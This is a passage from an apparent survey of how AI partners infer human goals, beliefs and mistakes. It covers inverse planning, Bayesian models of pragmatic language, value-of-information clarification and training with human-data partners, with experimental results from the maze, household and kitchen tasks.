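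In one scenario, the player picks up a red key, which is needed only for the circular gem. The player also needs a blue key to reach that gem, but walks past box 1. Participants and the model both inferred that the player didn't believe box 1 held a blue key. Over 18 scenarios, the model's probabilities correlated 0.93 with people's judgements about goals and 0.92 with their ratings of beliefs. A simpler model assumed that the player always moves physically closer to the goal, so it couldn't account for a detour to fetch a key. Its correlations were only 0.17 for goals and 0.04 for beliefs.

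The belief result depended partly on the prior, falling to 0.86 when Ying and colleagues treated every arrangement of keys as equally likely instead of giving each statement an even chance of being true. The observers had to work out what the player knew, but this task was easier than the kitchen with the inattentive human because the player's beliefs were always correct.

### People are not noisy optimisers

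Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that they are random and independent of each other, and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Since the 1970s, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways in which people's decisions depart from rational choice. Ho and Griffiths (2021) state in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that the assumption of human rationality is false, but that it appeals to engineers because it applies to any new situation once they know what the person values. A catalogue of known biases describes people more accurately, but it's hard to predict which bias will dominate in a new situation.

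Systematic errors are worse for inverse planning than random ones because they don't average out. Suppose a human cook always walks around the left side of the counter, even to fetch a plate. The AI cook in the worked example treats each left step as fresh evidence, and after three of them it puts the probability of "onion" above 0.99. More data makes it more confident but no more accurate. It could avoid this error if its designer had anticipated the habit and included it as a hypothesis.

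The Boltzmann model can also misjudge a person's goal when the person's plan fails. Alanqary and colleagues used a maze with three gems, in which each key opens one door and then disappears. In one animation, the agent wants the red gem but opens the first door before collecting the other keys it will need, and gets stuck at the second door. People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. At that moment, the Boltzmann model lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. The model assumes that the agent plans all the way to its goal, so it rates a move that makes the goal unreachable as very unlikely.

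Backtracking also misleads the Boltzmann model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed people an agent that picks up one key, as though heading for the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue one. People switched their guess to blue, but the model still rated yellow as more likely. Because the model adds noise to each action, it makes an agent fairly likely to undo what it has just done for no reason, whereas a person who turns back has usually remembered something.

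Observers have limits, as do the people they watch. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) studied tasks with many ways to reach the same goal. They showed 47 adults in Japan part of the path of an agent collecting coloured shapes to assemble a product. The participants then rated how likely the agent was to be making each of four products. Full inverse planning compares the agent's path with every possible way of making each product, so if there was a shorter route to product A, it counts the agent's longer route as evidence against A. Participants often didn't notice the shorter route, and favoured the product that seemed to follow naturally from the path so far.

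Full inverse planning had a correlation of 0.77 with the participants' average scores. The correlation was 0.92 for a version that favours plans that are easy to predict from the path so far. The full model fitted less well when the agent had more kinds of shape left to collect. These figures probably overstate how often people depart from full inverse planning, because the researchers designed the nine tasks so that the two models would disagree. Some participants' scores also matched the full model better than the modified one.

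This finding is a problem for inverse planning as a theory of human observers, but not necessarily for its use in an AI partner. The AI cook needs to work out what the human wants, and an observer who misses the shorter route may get that wrong. Agreement with human judgement is useful evidence when no one can check the true goal, but when the goal is known, it is better to test whether the AI inferred it correctly.

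### Behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that designers can't solve these problems by learning a person's errors along with their goals from observation alone, no matter how much data they have.

One model describes a person with two components. A reward function R measures how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for how the person acts in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and wants to recover R. But the policy alone does not determine R, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

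Take a cook who always fetches onions. Three explanations fit perfectly:

- The cook values fetching onions and picks the best action.
- The cook hates fetching onions and picks the worst action.
- The cook has no preferences and follows a fixed routine.

The choice rule contains the same ambiguity, since exp(β × Q) doesn't change if both β and Q change sign. The worked example avoided it by assuming β is positive. Watching the cook in other kitchens wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

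When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, all three explanations of the cook are close to the simplest possible, because each adds little to a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't even settle whether a person wants something or its opposite. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it occurs.

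The last step is weaker than the others. They prove that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest, provided the programming language is reasonable. They only conjecture that the realistic explanation is much longer, supporting this with arguments such as the variation between cultures in what people consider rational. The conjecture seems plausible, but even without it, the proof about reversed preferences would be enough to show that simplicity is an unreliable guide.

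This result matters less for predicting what a person will do than for helping them. All three explanations predict that the cook will walk to the onions, so an AI cook that only has to stay out of the way could use any of them. But if the AI has to help the cook, it matters a great deal whether the cook likes fetching onions. An AI that knows nothing about the reward function can't choose a policy that guarantees a loss below half the maximum possible loss.

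Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and errors, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. In the kitchen game, the designer can make strong assumptions because both players earn points for soup, the list of useful errands is short, and few people play to lose. In a home or an office, much less is fixed in advance.

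### Planners with limited search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the planner that looks all the way ahead with one that stops early. Each time their model of a person searches for a plan, it draws a random limit on how many situations it can consider. When it reaches that limit, it carries out the partial plan that leads to the most promising situation it has found. It plans again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is also noisy, so the simulated person sometimes explores a poor option. Mistakes in this model come from bad planning, so one bad plan can explain a whole series of bad steps.

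To infer a goal, their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works as follows:

1. It draws a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and the beginning of a plan.
2. When the person acts, it extends only those plans that don't yet reach the current step.
3. It raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted what happened and lowers the weight of the rest.
4. If a few hypotheses come to hold most of the weight, it discards the weak ones and makes copies of the strong ones. It can also propose new plans, or bring back a goal that it dropped too soon.

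The reduction in computation comes from step 2. A standard method must compute the best action in every situation for every goal before the person moves.

The researchers compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person is trying to achieve by applying the Boltzmann choice rule to a full plan for each goal. They ran that method in two versions. One samples situations evenly. The other has advance knowledge of the paths that the agents will take, which makes it a useful benchmark but impossible to use with a live partner. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, with the average computing time per action in brackets:

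| Task | SIPS | Standard method | With advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 0.67 (2.55 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.01 s) |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 0.91 (4.15 s) | 0.56 (63.6 s) | 0.96 (2.12 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 0.87 (28.0 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.00 s) |

In the gems and servers tasks, the standard method did no better than guessing because it couldn't finish its planning. Planning everything in advance was faster and more accurate in Taxi, which has only 125 possible situations, compared with about 100,000 in the gems task. A kitchen with 20 free squares would have roughly 24,000, counting the two players' positions, what each holds and how many onions are in one pot.

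The agents in this comparison either planned optimally or followed the same limited-search model that SIPS assumes, which favours SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tested it on 30 paths from each of five people. It ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gems task and 73% in the spelling task. These results are encouraging, but the group was very small. In a pilot study, eight people also judged the agent's goal on ten paths. SIPS correlated 0.89 with their judgements, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method with advance knowledge.

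The designer of a planner with limited search assumes something about how people think, rather than inferring it from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call for added assumptions of this kind, so the planner doesn't refute their argument. Resource rationality, which Ho and Griffiths describe as maximising expected utility subject to computational costs and cognitive limitations, gives a general reason to favour this assumption. If many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time, one principle might predict them in new situations without a separate list. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can do this in full, since it would mean finding the environment in which each human bias was optimal, but it is much easier to model a cook who doesn't think ten steps ahead.

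### Modelling mistakes

People also mix up their goals and make mistakes when carrying out actions. Alanqary and colleagues added both kinds of mistake to the limited-search model. At each step, the simulated agent may swap its goal for a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it is trying to spell. It may also take an action it didn't plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

Two experiments tested the model, each using 16 animations in which people chose the agent's most likely goal at several points. In the maze with gems, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and the correlation was 0.86. In one of these animations, the agent spells "paer" and later corrects it to "pear". Both the people and the model inferred the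 intended word once the four letters were in the stack. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The extra detail didn't always help. When the agent in the maze took only a few false steps, models that allow only for action errors fitted people's judgements slightly better than the full model. In the block task, the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that random noise explained those mistakes well enough because they took only one or two moves to undo. The simple choice rule may therefore be sufficient for a steady player in a small kitchen. The full model is worth using when people commit to a bad plan and follow it for some time.

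People could infer the goal despite a mistake without knowing what kind of mistake it was. When asked afterwards about the last animations, they noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the maze cases and 70% of the block cases that contained a mistake. But in the block task they correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. An AI partner might likewise get the goal right while being unsure whether the person slipped, forgot or planned badly. It would need to know which of these happened to prevent the next mistake.

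Other researchers have added assumptions about specific biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it promising to start from the strong assumption of Boltzmann rationality and use data to adapt a flexible planner to the person's systematic errors.

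### Cost and hand-built hypotheses

All of these methods choose among hypotheses that someone has written down. The posterior probabilities always add up to one, so if the true goal is missing, the method assigns all the probability to wrong ones. In the running example, the human may be stepping left only to get out of the way. The AI cook couldn't consider this because it had only two hypotheses, "onion" and "plate", and it was 98% sure of "onion" after two steps. Suppose it adds "stepping aside" with a prior of 0.2, splits the rest evenly between the other two, and assumes that someone stepping aside goes left or right at random. Two left steps then raise the probability of "onion" to 0.85 and lower that of "stepping aside" to 0.14.

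Longer lists of possible goals and beliefs require more computation. Ten independent yes-or-no beliefs give 1,024 combinations, and the system has to consider each one under every goal. Ying and colleagues could check every combination of gem and box contents because their mazes were small. In the server task, SIPS needed 375 seconds to start and then 6.6 seconds for each action, which is far too slow for a cook who has to move at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the goals in their model come from a short, fixed list, whereas people can pursue any number of goals, and often pursue one for the sake of another.

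*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model for much of this work. It answers questions about what someone in a story or a described video wants or believes. The language model extracts the events and proposes the mental variables the question requires, with a few possible values for each. It also estimates the probabilities that a designer would otherwise derive from a planner, such as how likely a person with a certain goal and belief is to take a certain action. AutoToM then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

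It begins with as few variables as possible, looks only at the latest moment, and scores its model of the person by

U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, and α sets the price of each added variable. If the score is too low, it adds a variable such as a goal or a belief. If that isn't enough, it includes an earlier moment.

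In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. The system has to infer whether she thinks they are fresh. Its first model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, but doesn't establish whether she saw the damage, so each answer gets a probability of 0.5. The entropy is then 0.693, and a penalty of 0.04 for the variables brings the score to −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. The system therefore adds Kavya's goal and her action. She has begun arranging the roses into a bouquet, which she wouldn't do if she wanted fresh flowers and knew about the damage.

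In the version of February 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, with GPT-4o as the language model. It averaged 80.9% correct, against 63.4% for GPT-4o answering directly. With variables that the researchers chose by hand, the same method reached 82.7%, so automating the choice cost less than two percentage points. The gain varied a good deal between the sets:

| Questions | AutoToM | GPT-4o alone |
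|---|---|---|
| ToMi, short stories about beliefs | 88.3% | 77.0% |
| BigToM, everyday stories like Kavya's | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| MMToM-QA, long descriptions from video and text | 75.5% | 44.0% |
| MuMA-ToM, several people, from video and text | 81.4% | 63.6% |
| Hi-ToM, beliefs about other people's beliefs | 72.5% | 50.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.3% on BigToM without an explicit model of this kind. Such a model seems to help most when the account is long or involves beliefs about other beliefs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro are now old, and newer language models might benefit less from one.

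AutoToM still relies on assumptions about how people think, but it takes them from the language model, where they are harder to inspect than in a planner. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, gives inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a variable that matters. Scoring can't reveal all of these errors, because a confident answer scores well whether or not it is correct. Each answer also requires several calls to the language model. The test questions are only about what someone thinks, wants or will do, and involve no partner waiting for the system to act.

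## Inferring intentions from instructions and dialogue

Inverse planning may need several steps of movement to tell two goals apart. A spoken request can do it at once, but only if the listener can work out what the words refer to. Suppose the two cooks can talk and the human says, "Can you get that one?" Literally, this is a question about the AI cook's abilities, and it doesn't identify an object. "That one" is probably a plate if the human is standing beside a finished soup, or an onion if the human has just dropped a second onion into the pot. The AI cook has to interpret the sentence using what the human is doing and can see.

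*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) classifies unclear instructions using the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. Listeners expect a speaker to give enough information, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. When a remark seems to break one of these rules, they look for an intention that would explain it. An incomplete instruction gives too little information, as when someone asks for a red key but will also need a yellow one. An ambiguous instruction, such as "unlock that door" in a room with two doors, has more than one plausible reading.

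### Working back from words to a goal

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this idea into a calculation, the rational speech act model. The listener asks what a cooperative speaker would have to mean for these words to be a good choice. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) sets out three layers:

1. A literal listener, L₀, considers only what the words mean and treats everything they fit as possible.
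2. A speaker, S, chooses words according to how well they would guide the literal listener to the intended meaning.
3. A pragmatic listener, L, hears the words and uses Bayes' rule to infer which meaning would have led the speaker to choose them.

For an utterance u and an intended meaning m, the speaker and the pragmatic listener follow these rules:

S(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])

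L(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

The parameter α plays the same role for words as β does for actions, and the cost term penalises long or awkward phrases.

Suppose a counter holds a red plate, a red bowl and a green plate, and the human, who has time for only one word, says "red". The literal listener gives the two red objects a probability of 0.5 each. But a speaker who wanted the bowl could have said "bowl", which fits only one object. With α = 1 and no word costs, that speaker says "red" with probability 1/3. A speaker who wanted the red plate says "red" with probability 1/2, because "red" and "plate" each fit two objects. If all three objects were equally likely initially, the pragmatic listener gives the red plate a probability of 0.6.

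The speaker's activity can reverse that conclusion by changing the listener's prior. If the human is ladling soup, the listener might start with a probability of 0.6 for the bowl and 0.2 for each plate. After hearing "red", the listener would assign the bowl a probability of 0.67.

The meaning can also be a goal or a plan instead of an object. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, report that models in which the listener reasons about the speaker's goals can account for hyperbole, irony and metaphor. But *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) identifies two limitations. The speaker in these models chooses from a known, fixed set of utterances, and most applications cover only a single turn of conversation. A cook can ask for a plate in too many ways to list, so a practical system needs another method of judging how likely a sentence is.

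### Combining words and actions in CLIPS

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) use a language model for that judgement. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the human has worked out a joint plan for what both the human and the assistant should do to reach the goal. Each hypothesis combines a goal with such a plan, and a planner uses the Boltzmann choice rule to compute how likely each action is under that hypothesis. As in other models of shared agency, planning jointly avoids the need to model further layers of beliefs about beliefs.

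CLIPS also has a model of how the plan leads to speech:

1. At each step, the human speaks with a fixed probability.
2. If the human speaks, the program runs the joint plan forward and keeps only the important actions, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door.
3. It selects a few of these at random to form a command in a simple formal language.
4. A language model, prompted with examples of commands and matching sentences, turns the command into ordinary English.

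To interpret a real sentence, CLIPS uses this process in reverse. For each plan π, it considers every command c the plan could have produced and asks the language model how probable the sentence u would be as a wording of that command:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π)

It then multiplies this by the probability of the human's actions, a, to get one posterior over goals, g, and plans:

P(g, π | a, u) ∝ P(g, π) × P(a | π) × P(u | π)

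In CLIPS, the language model scores only how well the wording fits and doesn't have to infer what the person wants. The planner tracks which doors are locked and which keys open them. Suppose there are three red keys, and the human asks for "the red key" after walking towards a yellow gem behind a particular red door. The request fits all three keys equally well, but CLIPS picks up the nearest one because the efficient plan for reaching the gem uses it.

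When inferring the human's goal, CLIPS must leave the assistant's own actions out of the evidence. The joint plan specifies what the assistant should do, so if CLIPS counted those actions, it would treat the assistant's standing still as a sign that the human's goal needed no help, which would give the assistant a reason to keep standing still.

Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each hypothesis by its probability, so it can help before it knows the human's goal. In one problem, the human asks it to unlock "the red door" when there are two red doors. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, because that is useful whichever gem the human wants.

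Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player version of the maze with doors, keys and gems, where the human moves for a while and then gives one instruction. They also tested it on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one problem, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

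They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. They also tested literal listeners, which carry out any action that fits the sentence. The "efficient" one does so in the cheapest way, while the "naive" one picks a matching object at random. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, saw a picture of the maze and the same rules as human raters. Plan length in the table is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means that reaching the goal took 26% longer:

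| Method | Maze: probability given to true goal | Maze: share of chosen help that was right | Maze: plan length | Household: probability given to true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
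| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 1.54 | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

Guessing at random among the four gems would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone were almost useless in the maze. Adding them to the instruction, however, raised the true gem's probability from 0.55 to 0.74. The researchers designed the problems to vary how much the words and actions reveal, so the table doesn't show how often people's requests need this kind of inference. CLIPS's results also correlated closely with the judgments of the 100 human raters, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help.

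The person receiving help was a program that followed a joint plan to the true goal, as CLIPS assumes people do. A real person might have no plan for the assistant or change their mind halfway. CLIPS also checks every combination of goal, plan and command, which becomes impossible as their numbers grow. GPT-4V's low score is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable.

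### The Instruction Inference task

Saad and colleagues adapted 16 of the same mazes to test whether a language model could do the whole task without a separate planner or an explicit posterior. Their agent, Tomcat, receives a text description of the maze, the human's movements and an instruction. It must decide whether the instruction is clear, infer which gem the human wants, and list its own actions and the human's next steps. Of the 20 scenarios, eight have clear instructions, six have incomplete ones and six have ambiguous ones.

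In the scenario that people found hardest, the human says, "Can you go get the red key?" while walking towards a blue key. There are two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door. The right response is to bring the accessible red key, so that the human can open a blue door and a red door on the way to the gem. Only 56% of the participants who saw this scenario identified the goal.

The researchers gave Tomcat two kinds of prompt. One contained two problems with explanations, similar to what the 52 human participants received. The other contained seven examples with step-by-step reasoning, plus some extra rules, including an instruction to apply theory of mind. The participants were students with science or engineering backgrounds, and each completed ten scenarios.

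| Who inferred the instruction | Correct goal | Optimal actions | Whole plan in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, seven examples | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, two problems | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seven examples | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two problems | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, seven examples | 30% | 51.3% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-27B, two problems | 5% | 30.4% | 5% |
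| Human participants | 80.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that, given the seven examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 matched people. The differences in identifying the goal were not statistically significant, but with only 20 scenarios, one extra correct answer raises a model's score by five percentage points. The participants also had much less guidance than those models, so the two-problem prompt gives a fairer comparison. With that prompt, GPT-4o was significantly worse than people at identifying the goal, and the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and people was just short of significant. The results show that good examples could bring a 2024 or early 2025 model up to the level of people with less preparation, at least in one kind of maze.

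Correctly inferring the goal didn't guarantee a correct plan. With two problems in the prompt, GPT-4o identified the goal in ten scenarios but produced a correct plan in only five. Even with seven examples, it labelled five of the eight clear instructions as unclear. An assistant that relied on these labels to decide when to ask for clarification would have asked unnecessarily in those five cases.

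### ALMANAC and people's own accounts

In both sets of mazes, the researchers knew what the human wanted because they had scripted the human's behaviour. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether language models can infer what collaborators are thinking. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, they asked real collaborators what they had been thinking during the Map Task, a route-drawing exercise from research on conversation. One person, the guide, has a map with a route on it. The other, the follower, has a similar map without the route and has to draw the route from the guide's directions. One landmark is in a different place on the follower's map, so the two sometimes have to sort out a misunderstanding.

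The dataset covers 25 pairs, who communicated only by text. In 13 sessions, the guide could watch the follower's drawing live. The pairs produced 2,987 actions, including messages, pen strokes and erasures. Participants annotated each of their own actions with labels for what the team was doing, how well their partner seemed to understand, and why they had acted. They also explained each action in their own words.

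Chen and colleagues then asked language models to predict the labels from the earlier actions, the person's earlier annotations and a short profile. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 19 of the sessions. The table gives the share of correct predictions on the other six, with the range across sessions where the guide could and couldn't see the drawing:

| Label | GPT-5.5, follower | GPT-5.5, guide | Trained Qwen3-4B, follower | Trained Qwen3-4B, guide |
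|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the team was doing | 0.68–0.72 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.81–0.88 | 0.37–0.51 |
| Partner's intent | 0.70–0.75 | 0.36–0.37 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.47 |
| Own reasoning | 0.59–0.60 | 0.29–0.32 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.28–0.30 |

Guides were harder than followers for all the models to predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that guides do much of their route planning and monitoring privately, while the messages followers receive shape their thinking more directly. People's own reasoning was the hardest label to predict, probably because partners discuss the shared task but don't always explain their motives. Training on the other sessions improved predictions a good deal for followers but much less for guides.

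For followers, GPT-5.5 scored 0.70 in sessions where the guide couldn't see the drawing and 0.75 where the guide could. The most common answer about the partner, that the two were "on the same page", made up about 60% and 71% of the test labels in those conditions. If followers chose it as often as guides, always giving that answer would score only modestly lower than GPT-5.5. The published shares combine both roles, so the actual margin could be larger or smaller.

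The label "partner intent" is also narrower than it sounds. Its options include "understood", "misunderstood" and "waiting for more information", but none describes what the partner plans to do next. A model could choose the right option without knowing whether the guide was about to send the follower left or right around a lake.

In a separate test, the models had to predict the person's next action. Guides could only send messages, so the type of action was uncertain just for followers. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the type of the follower's next action 56% of the time when the guide could see the drawing and 59% when the guide couldn't. Giving GPT-5.5 the follower's true annotation for that moment raised these figures only to 58% and 61%.

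Even that small gain may not have come from knowing the person's mental state. In the first condition, GPT-5.5 also reached 58% when it reasoned step by step without the annotation, and when it used its own guess at the annotation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in the same condition was 47% with no help, 51% with the true annotation and 60% with its own guess. One explanation is that the labels are too coarse to add much information beyond the conversation so far. For example, if the follower is "executing an agreed plan", the next step could still be either a pen stroke or a message.

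The true annotations had a mixed effect on predictions of what followers would write. GPT-5.5's score for similarity in meaning rose from 0.36 to 0.38 when the guide couldn't see the drawing, but fell from 0.32 to 0.17 when the guide could. The paper's discussion describes a rise from 0.17 to 0.38, but these numbers come from different conditions. The 0.17 may be a misprint, because the word-overlap score when the guide could see the drawing is also 0.17, and it fell only from 0.19. Similarity in meaning was also 0.34 when GPT-5.5 had the annotation and reasoned step by step.

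### What people can report about their own thinking

Participants annotated their actions after the task, when they knew how it had turned out. They may have forgotten what they were thinking or made up a sensible reason, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. To reduce this problem, the researchers interrupted each session when the drawing was 25%, 50% and 75% complete and asked participants to describe their thinking aloud. During the later annotation, participants saw a screenshot of each action and their closest spoken answer.

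The spoken answers had an average similarity of 0.43 with the same person's later explanations, compared with 0.33 with other people's explanations from the same stage of the task. This suggests that the later accounts preserve something specific to the person. But the participants could see their earlier answers and may have repeated them, and people also have their own ways of phrasing things. Even an explanation that stays consistent over half an hour can be wrong about what caused the action.

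A model's errors on this test are therefore hard to interpret. If GPT-5.5 predicts that a guide is correcting a mistake, but the guide reports carrying out the plan, either the model or the guide could be wrong. The labels are better evidence of how the collaboration seemed to the participants than of what drove their behaviour. Those impressions still matter for an AI partner.

### When to ask

An assistant that is unsure what someone means can test its hypotheses by asking a clarifying question. A good question has a different likely answer under each hypothesis. If "that one" could mean the plate or the onion, the answer to "Do you want the plate?" would show which, while "Do you want me to help?" would get a yes in either case.

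But the answer is valuable only if it could change what the assistant does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate this before asking:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

Suppose the AI cook assigns a probability of 0.7 to "that one" meaning the plate and 0.3 to it meaning the onion. Bringing the right object earns 10 points and bringing the wrong one earns nothing. Going for the plate now has an expected value of 7, while a clear answer would guarantee 10, so asking is worthwhile if it loses less than 3 points. If the AI cook is 95% sure, asking is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.5 points. In a fast kitchen, even a short exchange might lose more than that.

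Higher stakes justify more questions at the same level of uncertainty. If each outcome were worth ten times as much, the AI cook should accept ten times the penalty for asking. But it shouldn't ask which of two soups the human wants to serve first if both need the same plate, however unsure it is. A fixed confidence threshold for asking ignores both the stakes and whether the answer would change what the AI does. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking, on tasks ranging from guessing animals to medical diagnosis.

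*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes agents that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. The paper reports that this raised the average success rate by 3.7% while adding about 0.3 steps, and recommends that agents ask selectively.

Sometimes it is better to act and let the person correct the result. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include that option in their system, REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a question and, where corrections are possible, the user's response to an immediate attempt. It asks only if asking has the higher expected net value.

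On household tasks where the assistant had to respect a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked, so some of its advantage probably came from making better use of the answers. In a separate question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often found that asking first had no benefit.

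By the same reasoning, the AI cook may as well set off for the plate if the human can call out "No, the onion" after one step. If the mistake would be hard to undo, such as putting the wrong ingredient in the pot, it should ask first. The users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments were language models, which answered whenever the assistant asked. A busy person may ignore the question or give an answer as ambiguous as the original request, which makes asking less useful.

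## Learning partner models from data

In inverse planning, a designer or a language model has to supply the hypotheses about the partner, and the system chooses among them. A system can instead learn how partners behave from recorded games or from practice. The easiest practice partner to obtain is a copy of the system itself, but practicing with a copy prepares it poorly for working with people.

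### Why practice with copies fails

In self-play, an agent learns a task by practising with copies of itself. It usually does so through reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its policy towards those that earned more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten experts at competitive games such as Go. In a cooperative game, however, the agent learns to rely on its partner acting exactly as it would.

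Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a guessing game to show how agents that train together can fail with new partners. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Bob sees the signal and guesses the number. The pair gains a point if he is right and loses one if he is wrong, and either player can pass for zero points. One pair of agents that train together may settle on A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4. Another pair may swap B and C. Each pair scores a point in every round. But if Alice from one pair plays with Bob from the other, he gets 1 and 4 right and confuses 2 with 3. Their average score is then zero, the same as if they passed every round.

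The two codes are equally good, and training each pair for longer wouldn't make the codes match. Zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner the agent never met in training, requires an agent that either avoids arbitrary conventions or quickly works out which one its partner uses.

Carroll and colleagues saw similar conventions in the kitchen game. In Coordination Ring, where players carry things between opposite corners of a loop, the self-play agents usually expected traffic to go one way. People had no such preference, so agents and people kept colliding until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot, and an agent would wait for the human to deliver a soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one.

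Carroll and colleagues also trained agents as a group, pairing them with each other and regularly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best, but these agents failed with people in much the same ways. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the group having little variety. When agents share a reward and learn together, each does better by playing as the others do, so they end up playing alike.

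### A model cloned from human games

Carroll and colleagues addressed this by training the agent with a partner that played like a person. For each layout, they split their recordings of human pairs into two halves and used behaviour cloning to build a model of human play from each half. The agent began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the first model, using reinforcement learning to find the policy that earned the most reward with it. The second model stood in for an unfamiliar human during tests.

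The trained agent doesn't use the clone during play. What it learned about people from the clone is part of its own policy, so nobody can inspect or correct that knowledge separately from the rest of the policy.

With the stand-in human, the self-play agents scored far less than they did with copies of themselves, and struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent trained with a clone of human play did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and assigned each to play with one type of agent in all five layouts. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than either kind of agent trained without human data. It beat both in three layouts and roughly equalled the better one in the other two.

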